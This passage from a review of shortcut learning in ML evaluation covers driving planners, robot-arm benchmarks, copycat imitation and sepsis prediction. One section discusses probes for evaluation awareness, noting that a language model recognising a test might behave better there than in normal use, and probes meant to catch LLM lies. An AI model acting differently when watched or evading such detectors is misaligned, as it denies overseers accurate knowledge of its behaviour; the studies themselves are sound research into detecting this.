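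Most of the memories came from drives several weeks before or after the test scene. They could show the road layout and perhaps how busy a junction usually is, but not where the other cars were at that moment or whether the light was red. For comparison, Löwens and colleagues trained versions with ego status alone and versions with a detailed road map.

| Inputs | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Bench2Drive, driving score | Bench2Drive, success (%) |
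|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego status | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 | 2.4 |
| Ego status and road map | 86.6 | 40.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ego status and memories | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 | 9.5 |
| Ego status and cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 | 30.5 |

With the ego-status version as the baseline, memories reproduce about 88% of the gain from cameras on NAVSIM v1 and 91% on v2. On Bench2Drive, they reproduce 47% of the gain in driving score and only 25% of the gain in success rate.

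Although the memory version can't see traffic, it avoided at-fault collisions on NAVSIM v1 almost as reliably as the camera version (subscores of 98.3 and 99.0). Löwens and colleagues explain this partly by its more cautious driving, which reduces its progress (86.0 against 90.0) but leads to fewer encounters within four seconds. Ego status explains the rest, because it reflects the recorded driver's braking, which has often begun when the test starts. On Bench2Drive, every route starts from a standstill, so the initial speed provides no such clue.

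DrivoR's performance is unlikely to come from memorising the test locations, even though NAVSIM's training and test drives share many roads. Löwens and colleagues retrained the camera version without any drives from Pittsburgh and tested it there, and its NAVSIM v2 score rose from 39.0 to 42.7.

These results show that a planner can score 91.1 on NAVSIM v1 without reacting to current traffic, though DrivoR may well react to it. The human driver scores 94.8, so fewer than four points remain to reward that ability. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) similarly describes the test as largely saturated. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) gave planners the true state of the scene instead of images. The best of them scored 87.9, only moderately above the 84.0 of the strongest camera-based planner in that comparison. DrivoR scores higher than both, so scores on this benchmark depend on the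 quality of the planner as well as its view of the traffic.

Removing the cameras can lower scores more in closed-loop driving than on single plans, but it does not always. In RealEngine, a simulator with photorealistic images, the memory version matched the camera version on single plans (87.1 against 86.6) but fell behind when it had to keep driving (72.3 against 88.2). When the simulator inserted extra road users, the memory version scored 28.1 against 53.8. These tests cover only 14 scenes and 21 inserted hazards. In HUGSIM, another photorealistic simulator, the gap was smaller (32.2 against 36.4), although the drives lasted up to 56 seconds. HUGSIM's 87 scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes, so a long closed-loop drive can be as easy as a short recording.

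Testing only single plans can also hide failures unrelated to traffic. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 269 turns from three photorealistic simulators. Four planners produced successful plans for 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns but completed only 9–68% of the simulated turns, even under a more lenient rule. Across the planners they tested, only about a tenth of the failures were at-fault collisions with other vehicles. Every NAVSIM recording starts from a position that a human driver reached, so the planner never has to correct its own heading errors. In closed loop, small heading errors inside the junction often took the car off the road.

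### What newer planners do with their cameras

Disturbing the inputs of individual planners gives mixed results. *VITAL* (2026) shuffled its planner's visual input, and the NAVSIM score dropped to 52.3, below the 66.4 scored by a network given only ego status. A planner that ignored its cameras could not have lost that much. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that blurred or darkened images lowered AutoVLA's score by 7.2 points on average, but ReCogDrive-2B's by only 1.9.

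*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, a planner that writes out its reasoning before it plans. On 120 recorded clips, removing the history of the car's own motion shifted the planned distance along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The cameras had a much larger relative influence on sideways movement. This planner therefore seems to steer using its cameras but still follow the old pattern for speed, which it sets largely by how fast the car was already going. A single overall error would have hidden this difference. The test measured how far the plan moved, which doesn't show how much worse it got.

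A proxy can also harm driving in ways that a benchmark score doesn't show. *EponaX* (2026) compares versions of a planner with and without the car's current motion as an input. Removing this input lowered the NAVSIM v1 score only from 90.7 to 90.2, and raised the score on the harder v2 test from 39.1 to 40.8. In road tests on a route of about 20 km, the version with the input tended to continue whatever the car was already doing, and the developers left the input out.

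### Faults in the closed-loop benchmark

Bench2Drive separates planners with and without cameras better than NAVSIM does, but it also has shortcuts. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined the controller, the software that turns a planner's proposed path into steering for the simulated car. Bench2Drive's default controller also receives a target point on the correct route, and under certain conditions it steers towards that point instead of following the planner's path. In some scenarios, this happened in more than half of all frames.

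Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this off and repeated the test on a standard subset of ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76 and its success rate from 30% to zero, so much of its apparent skill had come from the controller. VAD's score barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. They also tested a proxy-only baseline, a car that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the target point. It scored 48.57 under the default settings, within five points of both planners.

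AD-MLP's poor result therefore doesn't prove that every car without cameras does badly on Bench2Drive. The scores of 18.1 and 48.57 are not directly comparable because the routes differ, but a car without cameras evidently does far better when it can follow the target point. The gap that Löwens and colleagues found is firmer evidence because they compared versions of the same planner. The size of that gap could still depend on the controller if their planner used the default one, because replacing the steering helps some planners much more than others.

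The target point causes a second problem. It usually lay about 5 m ahead of the car in the training data, but during the test UniAD received points at a median distance of 64.6 m, far outside the range it had learned from. With the steering fault already removed, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues brought the test distances closer to those in training. UniAD's score rose from 19.76 to 26.06 and VAD's from 52.49 to 59.32. A low score on the original benchmark can therefore reflect unfamiliar target distances as well as poor vision.

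Like the road-edge measure, Bench2Drive's comfort score rewards a car for standing still. It divides each drive into one-second pieces and counts those without harsh movements. A stationary car passes every time, while errors in units and sampling rates make most real driving fail. Across eight planners, the score correlated at 0.97 with the share of time spent stationary. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the errors and counted comfort per stretch of road instead of per second, which reduced the correlation to 0.06. Among the planners Löwens and colleagues listed, the DrivoR version with neither cameras nor memories had the best comfort score on the original measure, 86.9, and the lowest driving score.

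## Testing on cases where the proxy and the target disagree

An evaluator can test whether a model follows the proxy or the intended evidence by building cases where the two point to different answers. Psychologists call this a cue conflict. For example, when Li and colleagues set a driving planner's speed reading to zero while its images came from a moving car, it planned to stay almost where it was.

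### What a conflict can reveal

In a conflict case, the proxy and the intended evidence lead to different answers. The model can give the answer that follows from the proxy, the one that follows from the evidence, or something else. An evaluator should count each outcome separately, because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish all three. A model with 0% accuracy may have followed the proxy every time, or the unfamiliar input may have disrupted it.

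A crossed design includes cases where the proxy and the target agree as well as cases where they disagree. If each is either "yes" or "no", there are four groups, and *r* is the percentage of cases in a group where the model answers "yes".

| | Target: no | Target: yes |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy: no | r₀₀ | r₀₁ |
| Proxy: yes | r₁₀ | r₁₁ |

effect of the proxy = ½[(r₁₀ + r₁₁) − (r₀₀ + r₀₁)]

effect of the target = ½[(r₀₁ + r₁₁) − (r₀₀ + r₁₀)]

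In a benchmark with a strong proxy, the proxy and the target agree in almost every case. On those cases, a model that follows only the proxy and a model that follows only the target both score r₀₀ = 0 and r₁₁ = 100. Their scores differ only where the proxy and the target disagree. There, the model that follows the proxy scores r₁₀ = 100 and r₀₁ = 0, while the model that follows the target scores r₁₀ = 0 and r₀₁ = 100.

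For numerical answers, a conflict can also measure how much weight each cue gets. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, asked six vision-language models for the position of a marker on a ruled line. The image put the marker at position *v*, and a sentence gave an interval with its midpoint at *t*, slightly off. If the model answers *a*, the weight it gives the image is

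w = (a − t) / (v − t)

With the marker at 0.60 and a midpoint of 0.50, an answer of 0.53 corresponds to a weight of 0.3 on the image. An ideal observer gives more weight to the more reliable cue, as the best linear model did in the speed example. In all six models, the image's weight rose with its reliability, but at only 11% to 82% of the ideal rate. But between 39% and 78% of the answers exactly matched the midpoint given in the sentence. An average weight of 0.3 therefore often meant that a model copied the text on most trials and read the image on the rest, so an evaluator should look at individual answers as well as the average.

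### Editing a case without adding a new cue

Most conflict cases are made by editing ordinary ones, and the edit itself can change the model's prediction. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model recognises pneumonia by a hospital's watermark, and pastes the watermark of a hospital with many pneumonia cases onto a healthy patient's X-ray. If the model now predicts pneumonia, it may have followed the watermark, or it may have reacted to a visible border around the pasted patch or to the patch covering part of a lung. To separate these explanations, the auditor can cut out each X-ray's own watermark and paste it back in the same way. This control edit should leave the predictions unchanged if the model isn't reacting to the editing itself.

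Another solution is to vary the proxy while keeping the edited image the same. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, such as making a banana purple, and asked for the colour of either "the banana inside the box" or "the object inside the box". The word "banana" suggests yellow, and any side effect of the recolouring is the same for both questions. Naming the object reduced a model's probability of reporting the visible colour by 0.04 to 0.09. For objects with no typical colour, naming had no such effect. The word was therefore a real but weak cue. The models reported the visible colour for 64% to 79% of the undegraded images.

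The edited case must also remain solvable. For example, to test whether a robot follows instructions, the new instruction should name a different object that is within reach. If the object isn't there, the test shows how the robot handles an impossible request instead.

### Robot arms that follow the scene

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out written instructions, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Researchers use it to compare vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects and goals as its training tasks. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. A model can therefore score well by replaying a movement it has learned for a scene.

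Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that rewording the instructions lowered the success rate of one leading model, OpenVLA-OFT, only from 97.1% to 81.5%. The model could either understand language well or hardly use the instruction. When they left the instruction blank, its success on the LIBERO-Object suite barely changed. The model therefore doesn't need the instruction there, but this test doesn't show what it would do if the instruction called for a different task than the scene suggests. To test that, they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to carry out the original task.

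Fei and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely is too broad even for their own results. Rewording the instructions cut the older OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5% to 26.8%, which could not have happened if it had ignored the text, and blank instructions considerably worsened OpenVLA-OFT's performance on tasks with many steps.

Zhou and colleagues changed the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. Models that had scored above 90% on the original benchmark fell to 0.0% under some of these changes, mainly when objects were moved or the task changed. The recorded movements are better evidence than the scores of what the models were following. When the salad dressing was removed, the arm still reached for its usual place and closed its gripper on nothing, and when the instruction was replaced with "xxx", it still fetched the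 bottle. These are individual examples without counts. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, still succeeded in 38% of attempts when objects were moved in the LIBERO-Goal suite, while OpenVLA and the older π0 never did.

Xie and Alanwar used robot experiments to explain why the instruction seems to matter in some tests and not in others. They compared test suites that differ in how much the instruction adds to what the scene already shows. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. In LIBERO-Object, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so the arrangement also identifies the task. They kept the starting scene fixed, swapped in the instruction for another task that was possible there, and checked which task the arm completed. They also degraded the instruction step by step, down to gibberish and empty text.

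| Suite | Model | Did the instructed task after a swap | Success with gibberish or no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 10–13% |
| LIBERO-Goal | π0.5 | 97% | 7–12% |
| LIBERO-Object | OpenVLA-OFT | 0–1% | 97–100% |
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 28% | 62–72% |

On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT did the scene's usual task in 97–100% of episodes with swapped instructions, even when the instruction named another object in view. On LIBERO-Goal, it followed the swapped instruction almost every time. With gibberish instructions, it still succeeded in 10–13% of LIBERO-Goal episodes because the arm carried out one default task, such as turning on the stove, which is the right one about one time in ten.

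A single OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all the suites followed swapped instructions in 98% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal and in none on LIBERO-Object, so differences in training between models can't explain the gap. Whether the model follows instructions depends on whether the scene alone is enough to identify the task.

After a swap on LIBERO-Object, π0.5 did the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. Reporting only the 28% success rate would not distinguish episodes where the model followed the layout from those where it did neither task.

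Xie and Alanwar then tried to create a shortcut on purpose. They trained a model on LIBERO-Goal with a square in the corner of every image, using a different colour for each task. The model didn't learn to use the square. When the square and the instruction disagreed, it followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, against 93% for a model trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it did the task that the square indicated only 7–8% of the time. They argue that the base model could already use instructions, so nothing in training pushed it to learn a second cue. Finding a perfect proxy in the data therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on it.

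### Instructions that override sight

A model can also follow the instruction too closely and neglect what its cameras show. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. They first swapped the requested object with another one in the scene. Five models went almost exclusively to where the requested object had stood in training.

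This result has two possible explanations. The model may have recognised the scene and repeated its usual movement, or it may have linked the object's name to a remembered place. Both lead to the same spot. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues left the scene alone and asked for a different object in it, one that had stood somewhere else when it was the target in training. The gripper now had three informative destinations:

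| Where the gripper closes | What the model follows |
|---|---|
| The usual target of this scene | The scene |
| The place where the requested object stood in its own training task | The instruction, from memory |
| The requested object where it is now | The instruction and the current image |

OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went to the scene's usual target. π0, π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to the requested object's memorized location. This may explain many of the episodes in which Xie and Alanwar saw π0.5 complete neither task, because the wrong object is often at that location.

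The swapped scenes also contained an accidental cue. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes, but in two of the five tasks, the object's new position was where another task's target had been during training. The arm might therefore have been repeating a movement it had learned for that other task. Excluding those cases reduced the count to 29.

When Zhang and colleagues moved an object, π0.5's attention from the object's name to the image moved with it, so the model could apparently locate the object that its arm failed to reach. Cutting the direct connection from the instruction to the movement raised the number of successful reaches from 29 to 64, while cutting the connection through the image instead lowered it to zero.

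The increase is stronger evidence than the drop to zero, because a cut that only damaged the model would be unlikely to make it more accurate. The drop could partly reflect general damage, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which disrupting the exchange between images and text did much more harm on ordinary tasks than cutting the direct connection. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct connection, so an ablation on ordinary test cases would have suggested that it hardly mattered.

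### Body position as a shortcut

Most robot models also receive readings of the arm's own position, such as its joint angles or the location of its gripper. If every demonstration takes place at the same table, these readings can predict the next movement almost as well as the camera images can. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this on real robots in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* In one task, the arm had to put a pen in a holder. They collected all 300 demonstrations at a table height of 80 cm, then tested the trained models at 72 and 90 cm.

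| Model | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With position readings | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| With readings shifted to match the new height | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Retrained without readings, ordinary wrist camera | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Retrained without readings, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The second row shows that the failures came from a conflict between what the arm's position suggested and what the cameras showed. Shifting the readings removed that conflict without changing the table or the images, and the failures disappeared.

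Retraining without the readings raised average success across the real-world tasks tested from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% at new horizontal positions. It made almost no difference in familiar set-ups. On LIBERO, for example, average success was 93.8% with the readings and 94.5% without them. If the retraining ablation had been scored only on familiar cases, the readings would have looked harmless.

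The improvement depended on two conditions. First, the model had to output movements of the gripper relative to its current position, such as "3 cm down". When it output absolute positions or joint angles instead, it failed every test at new heights and new horizontal positions, even without the readings. Changes in joint angles don't work either, because the same change moves the gripper differently depending on the arm's posture.

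The second condition is that the cameras show everything relevant to the task. With only an overhead camera, success in the pen task was 22% at new heights and 13% at new horizontal positions. With two wide-angle cameras on the wrist and no overhead camera, success was 100% in both cases. The overhead view had apparently become another cue tied to the familiar set-up.

More varied demonstrations did not solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model that uses readings on demonstrations at table heights from 75 to 84 cm, it succeeded in only 12% of trials at new heights. Models without readings also have weaknesses. They may need further training for a new background, and an unused second arm occasionally moves unexpectedly.

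### Repeating the last action

A model that learns by imitation can also use its own past actions as a proxy, because people and machines rarely change what they are doing from one moment to the next. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) gives the example of a car that brakes and then accelerates. A "copycat" applies persistence to actions by always repeating the driver's previous one. In a recording with 100 predictions, it would be right 99% of the time, and its only error would come at the switch to accelerating, when a decision is needed.

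The paper proposes that the problem arises only when successive actions are strongly correlated and the model can work out the previous action from its inputs. Removing past actions from the inputs doesn't stop the model from working them out. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that models commonly recover them from a sequence of past images. Other researchers have called this problem "inertia" or "causal confusion".

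In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out that a copycat's error is low on both training and validation data, so they exposed it by making the earlier images conflict with the current one. They took moments when a simulated car was moving and the model's output would have kept it moving, and replaced all the earlier images with copies of the current one. The image history now looked like that of a stationary car, while the current image was unchanged.

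An ordinary imitation model stopped in 40.88% of these cases, although nothing in the scene required it. A model that gave extra weight to moments of change in training stopped in 22.96%, and the researchers' own method stopped in 16.18%. Some of these stops may be reactions to an unnatural input, since the other cars are frozen as well. The differences between the models are better evidence than the individual rates, because all the models received the same edit.

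Dropping the history made the ordinary model worse. In dense simulated traffic, it completed an average of 34 routes with the history and 13 with only the current image, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Chuang and colleagues kept the history but trained part of the network to predict how the action would change instead of the action itself, which reduced the benefit of copying. Their model completed an average of 52 routes.

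### Does a probe detect a test or the look of one?

Conflict cases can also test tools that researchers use to study models, such as probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. Several studies have used probes to look for evaluation awareness, a language model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in normal use.

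Researchers usually train such a probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages. But benchmark questions also differ in format, with numbered options and fixed templates. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied purpose and format independently. For normal use in a benchmark format, she had another language model rewrite user requests from real chats as exam questions. For tests in a casual format, she used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning. She also matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and chat messages. The table shows the percentage of prompts that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

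| Prompts | Context | Format | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Dialogue openings | Test | Casual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | Normal use | Casual | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests rewritten as exam questions | Normal use | Benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The crossed-design formulas give an effect on the usual probe of 97 points for format and 2 points for context. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone, without the exam template, had almost no effect, so the probe responded to the template rather than to formal language.

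The rewriting model had sometimes filled in an "Answer:" field, which real benchmark questions omit or leave blank, and this mistake nearly hid much of the effect. With these fields, the probe classified only 55–70% of the rewritten multiple-choice requests as tests. After Devbunova removed the fields, the figure rose to 94–95%.

When Devbunova trained a probe on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label, the effect of context rose to 96 points and the effect of format fell to 3. She takes this as a sign that a probe can learn the context if the training data separate it from the format. That conclusion is less secure than the first, because the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts and the probe could have learned to recognise each source. It correctly classified every opening line of a dialogue presented without the question that follows,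 although such lines contain little to show that they belong to a test. It also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as normal use, although they too are test prompts.

Devbunova notes that her study covers one model and only linear probes, and that some of the groups are approximations. She claims only that the usual probes can't demonstrate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

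In June 2026, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues reused her prompts in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* to test the models' own answers. On ordinary transcripts, the best of 37 models distinguished tests from normal use with an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On the crossed prompts, the best score was 0.622, and several models that had done well on the ordinary transcripts fell to about 0.5. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct dropped from 0.676 to 0.508. It correctly classified over 90% of the benchmark-style prompts from tests but almost none of those from normal use. Scores on the ordinary transcripts didn't predict which models would do better on the crossed prompts.

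Nayan and colleagues trained probes on one set of questions about whether a model is under test, then reworded the questions. Gemma's accuracy in answering them fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, while the probes' AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. They conclude that the model still represents the distinction when its answers no longer reflect it. But rewording keeps the content of a question, so a probe that relied on content that gives away the answer would also pass this test. Probes that succeed on new prompts whose format and content both suggest the wrong answer would be stronger evidence.

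### Lie-detection probes and role-play

Role-play creates a similar measurement problem for probes meant to detect lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three language models. Each model answered factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject the relevant facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the same model said as a helpful assistant.

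In this form, every false answer came with a system prompt that described a character, and every true answer came with the standard prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. To remove this proxy, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same character prompt. They also made truth conflict with compliance. The model had to give its answer in square brackets, but the correct answer broke this rule and the wrong one followed it. For "What is 7+6?", the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]".

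The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier probes and a new one, with true answers as the positive cases.

| Probe | What differed in its training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | System prompt asking for honesty or deception | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | Instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
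| DolusChat | True or false answer to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | True or false statement | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe | True or false statement, sometimes after an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score far below 0.5 is more informative than one near 0.5 because it shows that the probe ranks the answers consistently but in the wrong order. Its output must therefore depend on something negatively correlated with truth in these cases. With a score of 0.032, the DolusChat probe ranked the wrong but correctly formatted answer higher in about 97% of comparisons. The probe would have looked robust if the researchers had tested only the shared character prompt.

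The drop under the shared prompt has more than one cause. Placing a true answer after "You are a staunch flat-earther" removes the system prompt as a clue, but it also makes the true answer less likely than the false one and inconsistent with the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested likelihood and the character's stated beliefs in separate conflict tests. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three conflict tests on Llama.

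The new probe's perfect score on compliance is unsurprising because its training data included cases where the model had to disobey an instruction to answer correctly. Its 0.976 on the character answers is better evidence because it never trained on them. But passing a set of conflict tests rules out only the confounders those tests cover. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on all three conflicts but only 0.171 on answers under the same character prompt, so some other cue must be causing its errors. The study also covers only single exchanges and models of up to 70 billion parameters.

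The scores also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a probe as failing when it doesn't flag a false statement made in character, because the statement could still mislead a user. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier probes for often flagging harmless fiction and role-play. A probe that flags the flat-earther is right by the first standard and wrong by the second, and testing on conflict cases can't determine which standard should be the target.

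## Moving the prediction to before the proxy appears

In hospital records, one common proxy is a doctor's suspicion. A doctor who suspects a serious infection may order a blood culture, repeat other tests sooner than usual, start antibiotics and move the patient to another ward. These steps leave entries in many columns, so a model can still pick up the suspicion after an evaluator removes one or two. But the first of these entries usually has a time stamp, so the evaluator can keep all the columns and score only the predictions the model made before that time.

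### Suspicion in the timing of a test

The hour of a laboratory test can reflect what a doctor suspected. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to compare how well the timing of tests and their results predicted whether a patient would be alive about three years later. For each kind of test, one model received the result and another received the hour, the weekday and the time since the patient's previous test of that kind. Both also received age, sex and race. Timing was more accurate than the result for 118 of the 174 kinds of test that improved the prediction.

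Patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at 4 a.m. survived less often (85.4%) than patients tested at 4 p.m. whose count was abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%). Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so the hour of a test reflects the doctor's concern about the patient. Whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic explained only part of this pattern.

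Deleting every order and keeping only the results would therefore leave much of the proxy in place. Removing the time stamps as well might not be enough, because the number of results and the gaps between them still reflect how closely staff were watching the patient.

### How to cut the record

1. **Choose the event.** Look for the earliest recorded action that someone would take only after suspecting the answer, and use the time of the order, since the result or the first dose comes later. The choice depends on the claim. To check whether a model detects a disease before doctors suspect it, cut at the first diagnostic test. To check whether it could speed up antibiotics, cut at the antibiotic order.
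2. **Cut each record there.** Discard every prediction made after the event or after the diagnosis, whichever came first.
3. **Count the patients who drop out.** If a doctor acted immediately on arrival, there is no earlier prediction to score. The remaining patients took longer to recognise and are probably harder cases. Scoring the old and the new cut on the same patients keeps this change in the mix from passing for an effect of the proxy.
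4. **Compare records of similar length.** A cut shortens the records of patients who fall ill but may leave the others whole.
5. **Run a control model that never had the proxy.** It also loses data when the record gets shorter. If the audited model loses more, the proxy may explain the difference.

Record length matters because many evaluations give each patient the highest score in the record. Suppose the scores are pure noise, with *n* independent scores for a patient who falls ill and *m* for one who doesn't. The highest of them all is equally likely to be any one of the *n* + *m* scores, so

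AUROC = n / (n + m)

If one group has three scores and the other has nine, a useless model gets 0.25 instead of 0.5. Real scores change slowly, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't reverse it. One remedy is to score everyone at the same times after admission and check who falls ill within the next few hours.

None of this is possible without reliable time stamps, which most datasets in the kidney disease review lacked.

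### The Epic Sepsis Model before treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment improves survival, but the first symptoms are vague. The Epic Sepsis Model, which the US company Epic Systems built into its medical record software, estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis so that staff can act sooner. The first version, from 2018, uses a weighted sum of data in the record to compute a score between 0 and 100 every 20 minutes.

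Those data include antibiotics, which doctors often start before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, partly because US quality rules reward early treatment. Doctors order blood cultures, which look for microbes in the blood, when they already suspect a serious infection. A high score may therefore reflect a decision the doctor has just made.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) used scores that the model produced during 77,582 adult hospital stays at the University of Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of these stays (4.9%). The researchers counted an order as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis if it was for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at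 least one such order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

They took the highest score before each cut and counted a patient as flagged if it reached 6, the hospital's threshold for an alert.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged (%) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79 | 16 |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38 | 8 |
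| Before the first of the four orders | 0.47 | 20 | 5 |

Patients with sepsis ranked higher than patients without it in 87% of comparisons over whole stays, 62% before the sepsis criteria were met and 53% before a blood culture order. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, the University of Michigan's summary for the public, gives these three figures. Before the first of the four orders, the figure was 47%. At that cutoff, the share of flagged patients who went on to develop sepsis was about the same as in the whole cohort, so an alert was no more informative than picking a patient at random.

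The AUROC depended heavily on the choice of event. Cutting at the order for fluids hardly changed it (0.61), but cutting at the first treatment order, for antibiotics or fluids, lowered it to 0.55, and cutting at the first diagnostic order, for lactate or a blood culture, lowered it to 0.49.

Record length probably explains part of the drop and why the last score is below chance. Sepsis patients stayed for a median of 268 hours and other patients for 86, so over whole stays they had more chances to get a high score. But sepsis patients met the criteria after a median of only 5 hours, while patients without sepsis never met them and kept their full records. If the scores were independent noise and these medians applied to everyone, the formula would give an AUROC of 0.76 for whole stays and 0.05 before the criteria. The real effect must be much smaller, but it raises the first score in the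 table and lowers the second.

Kamran and colleagues checked the effect of having less data in two ways. They first grouped sepsis patients by number of orders. In every group, the Epic model did worse before the first sign of suspicion than before the criteria were met, although the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose. They also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 before the criteria to 0.51 before the first order, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

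The simple model did not use orders, so its drop of 0.09 must come from the earlier and shorter records. The Epic model's extra drop of about 0.06 is therefore a better estimate of what the orders contributed than its full drop of 0.15. There is strong evidence, at least at this hospital, that this version of the Epic model failed to identify patients before clinicians did, but weaker evidence that it failed because it relied on their orders.

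An earlier study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), found an AUROC of 0.63 over 38,455 stays. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while generating alerts for 18% of all patients. Both studies used the same hospital and overlapping periods, so the 0.63 is hardly independent confirmation of the 0.62.

Epic disputed both studies. In 2021 it told TechTarget that the model was meant to find patients who are harder to recognise, and that it would probably have caught 183 in that study who might otherwise have been missed. Those 183 were 7% of the sepsis cases. In 2024 a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the same model in other workflows had reported that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner and had 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis. These results reflect what happens when staff see the alerts,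 which a test on old records can't measure.

### The second version

The 2024 figures do not describe Epic's current model, version 2, which was released in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it further on their own patients' data. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Version 2's inputs still include medication and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), so treatment could in principle affect its predictions.

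*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested locally trained copies of the model at four US health systems, on 227,091 hospital encounters with 7,401 cases of sepsis. The researchers again cut off predictions at the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, marked by an order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures.

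| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before first order | Median warning before first order (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 |

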